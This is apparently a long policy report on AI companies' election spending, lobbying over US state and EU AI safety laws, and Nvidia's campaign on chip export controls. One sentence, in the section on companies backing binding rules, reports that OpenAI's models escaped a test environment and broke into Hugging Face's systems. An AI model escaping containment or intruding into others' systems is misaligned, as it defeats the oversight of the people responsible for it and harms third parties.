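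In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, written for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) analysed FEC records and independent ratings of how close each race was. He found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores primary, and had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, 31 percent of it on competitive races.

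Sledge says the networks retreated once they saw how much the public disliked data centres and feared for jobs, but the networks did not confirm this. Another reason to spend early is that the primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat. Most of the $50.7 million went to competitive primaries, so the low share spent on contested general elections doesn't mean the networks avoided competitive races.

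Election results may also be a poor measure of the networks' influence. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the networks back people in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants to block a law may gain more from friendly members in safe seats than from a narrow win elsewhere.

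Candidates don't always side with the groups that spend money to elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who went on to support state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Public First also ran ads for him. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, has called for federal AI guardrails. On the other side, Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, but both had written major state AI laws before they ran, so the money can't have changed their minds about regulation.

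White told NPR in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that she thinks the main aim is to send a message to other candidates. This seems plausible. If a legislator saw what happened to Bores and quietly decided not to sponsor an AI bill, that decision could matter more than any seat, and the FEC's files would not show it. The opposite could also have happened, since Bores nearly won and became well known, and dozens of Democrats won in November after running against the technology industry.

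### What the records miss

The largest gap in disclosure is the identity of nonprofits' donors. If a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public may learn only the nonprofit's name. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic gave $20 million of that, which the public knows only because Anthropic announced it. The other $60 million or so came from donors the group didn't have to identify. Carson said they included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

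The second gap is issue advertising. An ad that praises or attacks a policy without asking anyone to vote for a candidate may count as neither lobbying nor election spending. A company that reports its spending under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying could pay for ads urging voters to call their senators about an AI bill and leave out the cost.

Super PACs can also hide where their money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that two super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, pay for almost everything through shell companies. Each had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to one of two Delaware corporations, which registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *AI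 Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither corporation appears to be a genuine, independent vendor.

The sums have grown since then. By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. The money went to ads, media placement and consulting. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The FEC hasn't ruled on the complaint because it doesn't have enough commissioners to act.

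The public still knows who funded these super PACs and which candidates they backed, but the vendors' identities also matter, partly because they can help outsiders detect coordination. If a super PAC and a candidate's campaign hire the same consultant, the consultant could carry plans from one to the other, and outsiders can notice this only if they know who the consultant is. The complaint is about reporting, so it doesn't need to show that this happened.

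Voters may also miss what the records do contain. Koltai's group, Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future funded one ad saying McAdams "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise ran ads for and against Trump's politics depending on the audience. None of the ads Koltai describes from the two networks mentioned AI, and a viewer who saw "American Mission" or "Jobs and Democracy PAC" on screen would have no reason to think of AI companies.

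### Proposals for fuller disclosure

In Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a study from September, the group calculates that AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. It calls for three changes to the law:

- Stronger transparency rules that make it easier to follow money from its source to its use.
- Stronger rules, with real enforcement, to keep outside spending independent of candidates and parties.
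- An end to the legal framework that lets corporations and wealthy people spend unlimited sums on elections.

The transparency rules would do the most to fix the problems in the AI spending records. A law could require nonprofits to name the original donors of money they pass to super PACs, and require super PACs to name the firms that ultimately receive their payments. Enforcement matters at least as much, because stronger rules would achieve little while the FEC can't act on complaints. The Center believes American Mission and Think Big have already broken existing rules.

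The case for tighter coordination rules rests less on the AI industry's conduct, because the Center accuses the two super PACs only of poor reporting, and no evidence has emerged that they planned their spending with candidates. Ending unlimited spending would go much further than disclosure and would require a constitutional amendment or a change in the Supreme Court's position.

Congress could separately require companies to itemise their lobbying reports, giving the amount spent on each bill and whether the company wanted it passed, changed or defeated. This would answer the question that Anthropic's filing leaves open and make it harder for a company to call for regulation in public while lobbying against a particular bill. Companies could still give vague answers, such as "supports with amendments", and dividing a lobbyist's time among 20 bills would involve some guesswork. Small safety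 groups that lobby would face the same paperwork with fewer staff to do it.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes behaviour. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future were public, and many OpenAI employees objected to them after the Bores race. He then backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, also distanced himself from it and said he wouldn't give again. Neither withdrawal would have been likely if the donations had gone through a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors, because no one would have known to complain.

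Voters might react the same way. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC commissioned the poll, and it's easy to tell a pollster that you disapprove of special-interest money. Still, the effect depends on voters knowing about the funding, which is an argument for naming the funders in the ad as well as in a filing.

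### Candidates' pledges

Some candidates voluntarily limit the corporate money they accept. According to End Citizens United, a campaign group quoted in TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026), at least 100 members of the incoming Congress, a record, have promised to reject corporate PAC money. More than half of the Democrats who won House seats from Republicans refused it.

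A candidate's pledge to refuse corporate PAC money doesn't restrict free speech, because it is voluntary. But it doesn't cover super PAC spending, which candidates can't refuse. Leading the Future could spend $1 million supporting a candidate who had made the pledge, and the candidate would not have broken it. Candidates could also publicly ask AI super PACs to stay out of their races, but a super PAC could ignore them.

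### The privacy objection

People who give money to unpopular causes may face harassment, boycotts or the loss of their jobs if the government publishes their names. The standard American example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights group whose members in Alabama faced reprisals in the 1950s when their membership became known. Mandatory disclosure at that time would have frightened some people out of joining.

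In the AI dispute, this objection applies to people on the safety side at least as much as to the industry. An OpenAI or Google employee who gives money to Public First Action is supporting rules that their employer might oppose, and might well not give if the employer could look up the donation. Brockman's case can also support the objection, since the pressure from OpenAI's staff can be seen either as accountability or as colleagues punishing him for his politics.

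The usual reply is that disclosure can be limited to large donors. A law could require disclosure only of donors who give more than, say, $100,000, which would leave nearly all employees anonymous and still identify anyone who gave millions. It could also cover only money that reaches election spending, so that someone who paid for a nonprofit's research would stay private. The second rule is harder to apply because, as came up with Anthropic's gift, money for research frees other money for elections.

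A company such as Anthropic has a weaker claim to privacy than a person does because it has no family to threaten or job to lose, although customers can boycott it and officials can retaliate against it. The risk of official retaliation is probably the strongest argument for corporate privacy, since an administration with a list of its opponents' donors could use the list when awarding contracts.

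## Disputes over AI safety laws in the United States and Europe

Spending records show how much companies pay to influence policy, but not how much influence they gain. Comparing a law's drafts with the changes companies requested gives a better idea of that influence. Disputes in California, New York, Washington and Brussels are documented well enough to attempt this comparison.

### California's SB 1047

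SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, test their models for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer before any harm occurred. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

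OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047, telling Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because risks such as biological weapons are matters of national security, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is a little unfair, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the protocols, but it said almost nothing about what the protocols should contain. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and urged a veto.

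Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state require each developer to publish a safety plan without prescribing its contents. Developers would share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener amended the bill in August, and a year later he wrote SB 53. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the amended bill and SB 53. Its sources are *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, who supported the bill, and the California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of SB 53.

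| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new state agency | Division removed, but an existing agency took over its main duties | No new regulator |
| Before any harm, enforce mainly honesty about safety plans | Fines only for harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for breaking the developer's own plan, failing to report or misleading the public |
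| 15 days to report an incident | Still 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| No whistleblower duties for contractors | Lighter duties | Contractors left out |
| No customer checks by cloud companies | Checks kept | No checks |
| Liability for catastrophes that depends partly on the quality of the plan | Added | Not included |

Wiener said his August changes met "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). He may also have wanted votes, since the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

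Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the veto followed an "intense lobbying campaign" by the industry. Newsom's stated reasons differed from OpenAI's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He rejected the argument that only Washington should act, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

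Newsom may have vetoed SB 1047 for reasons other than lobbying. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill, and Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had reason to worry about the industry even without lobbying. But he later signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models. Either he had changed his mind about size thresholds, or he had been more bothered by how demanding SB 1047's duties were than his veto message suggested.

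### SB 53

SB 53 included requested provisions that had been left out of SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline, and its basic design is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. But it omitted the liability provision, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic had also warned Newsom that with transparency rules alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a plan only partly address that concern.

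Another explanation for this design is the working group that Newsom set up after the veto. The group recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections in June 2025, and the floor analysis presents SB 53 as an attempt to carry out its recommendations. This explanation is still partly connected to lobbying, because the group would not have existed without the veto.

The working group's advice also doesn't explain the revenue threshold, because the group cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet quoted that warning when they asked legislators to cover risky models from small companies too. By raising the threshold, legislators moved away from the positions of both the working group and these trade groups. However, OpenAI had asked for something similar. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, its chief global affairs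 officer urged the state to exempt smaller developers (Lehane, 2025).

Lehane also asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept some federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, but signing the EU code doesn't exempt a company from the law.

Besides dropping the audits, legislators made several late changes that helped developers. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempted developers' misleading statements if made in good faith, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers. They refused other requests, including one for a 60-day period to fix violations without penalty. Large companies spent millions of dollars on a last-ditch effort against the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom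 Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. After Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

OpenAI's critics accuse it of intimidating supporters of SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from Encode AI, which backed the bill, and from Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Calvin made this public in October, saying OpenAI had demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Several other nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI also received subpoenas.

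OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its court fight with Elon Musk, who was suing over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode denied that Musk funded it. Kwon's explanation fits the subpoena to Encode better than it fits the request for messages about a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. Nothing suggests that the subpoenas changed SB 53. But a small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena, and neither a lobbying tax nor a limit on meetings with officials would prevent that expense.

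### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with strong majorities from both parties. Trade groups such as NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied against it, and by November they were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The AI industry's super PAC network had also targeted Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it.

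| Clause | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed at signing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | Much the same, in terms closer to SB 53 |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
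| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important change was the removal of the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only clause that could have stopped a release. Under the signed version, a developer can release a model that poses a serious risk as long as it publishes its plan, follows it and reports honestly. The fines are also a tenth of those in the June version. However, New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained a specialist office that the June version lacked.

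The trade groups wanted Hochul to reject the bill, but she signed it with amendments that helped the industry. She also had other reasons to make the amendments. They copied much of SB 53, which had become law in September, and this spared developers from following two different sets of rules. New York governors also often negotiate changes to bills before signing them. In December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which gave Hochul a further reason to stay close to an existing law.

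National politics may have helped the bill survive. According to a consultant quoted in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the bill's supporters had worried that New York's two Democratic senators would press Hochul for a veto, as Pelosi had pressed Newsom, but neither senator took a position. The consultant thought the industry's campaign for preemption had made it harder for Democrats to side with AI companies.

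### Attempts to preempt state laws

The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed by one vote in May 2025. The moratorium came with no federal rules to replace the state ones. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied it to $500 million in new broadband grants so that it would count as a budget measure and need only a simple majority. A state that took the new money and kept enforcing its AI laws risked losing its share of a $42.5 billion fund.

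Meta and Andreessen Horowitz pushed hardest, according to the consultant. Most companies left the lobbying to trade associations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). This makes their own positions hard to determine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", but Anthropic belonged to TechNet, which had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. OpenAI had asked for a national framework that would be "purely voluntary" and would override state laws.

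Cruz and Republican senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years, but it collapsed just before the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. A handful of Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium because the party could lose only three votes on the budget. Some objected to overriding the states or to favouring large technology companies. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that stops AI companies from imitating musicians, so the music industry's interests also helped defeat the moratorium.

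Supporters tried again in late 2025 to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. The December executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which it later did in Colorado. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the White House issued legislative recommendations in March 2026 and that states have kept passing AI laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said in 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The FRONTIER Act, which he introduced in June 2026 with Democrat Lori Trahan, offered national requirements in exchange for limits on state laws. After the November election, Trahan switched to floor preemption, which leaves stronger state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and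 audits when AI systems help build their successors. The election explains Trahan's switch much better than lobbying does, since the industry had wanted the opposite.

Some critics of the industry think a weak federal law would be as bad as none. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn of a national law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. They point to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits, when many campaigners had wanted to ban police from using the technology. But a national law would cover the many states that would never pass a law of their own, so even a modest one could leave most Americans better protected. This is much less likely for frontier models, because a safety plan that a developer publishes for California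 is in effect available to everyone.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Developers of those models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

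In 2022 OpenAI lobbied EU officials on the AI Act, telling them that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, TIME reported in 2023. Legislators didn't put such systems in the high-risk category. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer advised by a former French digital minister, had argued against strict rules. The final Act kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful models.

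Mistral's lobbying may have influenced the French government, but France also had its own reason to protect one of Europe's few serious competitors to American AI companies. However, ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while legislators were still working on the EU AI Act, made it much harder for them to leave general-purpose models unregulated.

The 2026 delay concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. The European Commission proposed a delay that November in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to the National Law Review. It postponed those rules from August 2026 to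 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

The companies got delays of 16 and 12 months instead of two years, and the duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The EU had a practical reason for delay even without the companies' letter. The technical standards were late, which made it hard for companies to prove that they complied, and many member states hadn't yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission was also under pressure to speed up Europe's economic growth, and the Trump administration was attacking EU technology rules.

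### Companies that backed binding rules

Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53 before it became law, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). Anthropic told legislators that the bill would make standard what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and that without the bill, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety. A company that already does what such a law requires has a commercial reason to support it, since complying costs little and rivals can no longer save money by doing less. The public still benefits if those rivals would otherwise have cut back on safety.

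OpenAI's position changed much more. In 2025 it had wanted a voluntary framework. By July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois and called for mandatory independent audits, incident reports and strong security standards. Illinois' law includes the kind of independent check that California had dropped. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor their models during training and testing as well as after release, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. Forkast reports that it also backed new California rules and called on Congress to pass mandatory national ones. Reuters covered the national call in September.

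Goryachev says that OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom doesn't name the bill or ask for a veto. OpenAI attributes its change of mind to an incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other motives are also plausible. Three large states had already passed laws of this kind, so OpenAI would have to comply anyway. Lehane argued that states should pass laws that mirror one another until Congress acts, and he warned against "policy creep". So in supporting strict rules, OpenAI is also supporting uniform ones, which would make it harder for any one state to go further.

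### The White House accord

Six companies joined a voluntary accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to AP. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Opponents of new laws can argue that the accord makes them unnecessary. It covers many of the leading American developers, they signed it within weeks of OpenAI's appeal to Congress, and a voluntary promise is easier to update than a statute. But the accord doesn't preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act or bind companies that didn't sign, and a signatory can stop its audits without paying a fine. At most, regulators might accuse a company of deceiving the public if it claimed to be keeping a promise it had broken.

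The accord could still make Congress feel less urgency, which might matter more than its legal status, but there is little sign of this so far. Trahan kept revising the FRONTIER Act after the signing, and Crowell & Moring describe bills from members of both parties, including one from Democrat Ted Lieu that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems.

### What case histories can show about cause

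The strongest evidence that a company influenced a law is a request from the company, a matching amendment, and a legislator who says the request led to the amendment. All three exist for SB 1047's August amendments. For most of the other changes, there is only a request and a matching amendment, which is weaker evidence when several parties wanted the same thing. For example, Hochul, the trade groups and OpenAI all had reasons to want New York's law to resemble California's.

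The requests that legislators refused are also evidence of how much influence companies had. If companies had gotten everything they asked for, that would suggest they controlled the text. In California and Brussels they got part of it, which could mean that legislators bargained with them or that legislators accepted good arguments and rejected bad ones. The quality of the arguments helps distinguish these explanations, which is why the removal of audits from SB 53 looks more like a result of pressure than the increase in its revenue threshold does.

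These disputes are also not a random sample, because journalists covered them for the importance of the bills and the publicity of the fights. If a legislator dropped an idea after one phone call from a lobbyist, there would be no draft to compare. The companies may also have weakened SB 53 before anyone lobbied on it, because Wiener wrote it knowing what had happened to SB 1047.

Case histories are even weaker evidence of what limits on lobbying would do, because none of these governments had a lobbying tax, a contact limit or a ban on the industry's election spending that could have changed the result. They do show which channels companies used. Anthropic and OpenAI made their main requests to California in letters that are now public, so a rule requiring disclosure of officials' contacts with companies would have revealed little more about those requests. It might have revealed much more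 about the moratorium, where companies let trade associations speak for them.

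## Nvidia and export controls on AI chips

The president and the Commerce Department make most decisions about chip exports, so a company that wants looser controls can lobby them directly, without a public hearing or a vote. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did this in 2025 and got much of what it wanted. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing tougher restrictions.

### How a chip export licence works

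The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews each licence application with other agencies and decides whether to approve the sale and on what conditions. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its computing performance and the speed at which it reads its memory fall below set limits. The applicant must meet the cap on shipments and the testing requirement, and certify that the exports won't delay any American customer's order. The applicant must also show that the buyer will screen its own customers, and must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

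Much of this lobbying happens in private. In early 2026 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia its draft conditions for sales of the H200 chip. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments, and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, relayed the Chinese companies' position to US agencies on a call. This account comes from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the proposed edits.

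The department says that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with applicants, according to Boursorama's *L'avocat de Nvidia affirme que les géants chinois de la technologie*. They have good reason to, since a badly drafted condition could block a sale the government meant to allow. But some of these conditions exist to restrain the buyers, so the buyers' edits deserve more suspicion than Nvidia's comments on matters such as how a lab should test a chip.

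### Nvidia's 2025 campaign

In 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. In August it approved H20 sales on condition that the government receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute forbids fees for export licences, so the deal may have been unlawful.

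Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Republican senator Jim Banks to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the House version left it out. Microsoft supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Both companies had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells these chips and Microsoft buys them and would have been given priority. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the measure would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

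The White House sided with Nvidia. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act in September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and officials pressed Congress again in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and, separately, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports that Senator John Kennedy remained sceptical. Lawmakers left the measure out of the final bill. On 8 December Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent share for the government.

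Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The effect of this lobbying is hard to judge because the White House had its own reasons to oppose the bill. The administration wanted American chips to spread around the world and had already made a deal for a share of sales to China. Huang's access to Trump may have mattered more than the lobbyists. Lau and colleagues write that the H200 decision came after months of lobbying by Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. However, there is no proof that Huang changed Trump's mind.

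Banks did get a requirement, similar to his proposal, that exports not delay American orders, but it is only a rule, which the Commerce Department can change on its own.

### What the licences led to

In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies.

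None of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US had approved for sale to Chinese companies had shipped by May. Chinese companies had pulled back from buying them after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 H200s each, Tom's Hardware reported in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping them.

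Nvidia won permission to sell H200s to Chinese companies but made few sales, mainly because of Beijing's reluctance. The small number of deliveries understates how much US policy had changed. The approved chips would have been enough for nearly 90 clusters of 10,000 H200s, each of which Tom's Hardware compares to the clusters used to train models of GPT-4's generation.

Two reports suggest that officials were under pressure to move quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), a republished story, reports that Teter told officials drafting the H200 terms that he had met Trump and Huang and that "He wants this to go fast". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pushed staff to speed up approvals. The Commerce Department says it handled the licences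 thoughtfully and professionally. If the first report is accurate, Teter was pressing the officials rather than informing them, because the president's wish for speed has no bearing on whether a chip is safe to export.

### Do controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Huang argues that chip controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, so they grow stronger while American companies lose sales. He has put China's AI market at $50 billion. He says Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology if they bought American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for strict export rules on satellites in 1998, compares the chip controls to those rules. Foreign manufacturers responded to the satellite rules by selling satellites without American parts. The former congressman also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips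 in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

Supporters of controls reply that China would build its own chips anyway. In 2014, years before the main American controls, its government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030. Supporters also say Chinese chips are still far behind. The former US official Chris McGuire, quoted by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks selling chips to China would help the Chinese chip industry, the opposite of what Huang expects, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest too.

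The main question is whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or short of factories. If Huawei struggles to find buyers, each Nvidia chip sold in China may take a sale from Huawei and slow its progress. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's computing power. For now, the evidence suggests that Huawei can sell all it makes. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed, its founder told investors he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips and been allocated 16,000.

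Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because Huawei can use its revenue and experience to build more factories and better chips. But China's government now has to approve each H200 purchase, and it has barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Selling more chips won't make China dependent on Nvidia if Beijing limits purchases to prevent that dependence. The growth in Huawei's shipments is also weak evidence against American controls, since Beijing's restrictions would have pushed buyers towards Huawei.

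### The chip measures in the 2027 defence bill

Congress may add three measures to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for chips above one performance level and ban sales of chips above a higher one to China and other countries of concern. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the ban would cover chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version that would make the ban permanent. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

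The version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that a House committee approved in January would also let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Mast compared this to the rules for foreign arms sales, but a president can veto such a resolution, and Congress has never managed to block an arms sale this way.

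The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to detect diversion to countries like China. As introduced in the Senate, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require chips that can verify their location. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence of diversion because networks are often slow, and a smuggler could keep the chip offline. An inspector would have to follow up in both cases.

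Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill explicitly does not require mechanisms, such as kill switches, that could hinder a chip's functions. That doesn't fully address the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's warning that location checks could create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Nvidia and other companies had also called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. This makes the infeasibility objection much harder to defend. The current version of the bill would accept inventory monitoring instead of location tracking.

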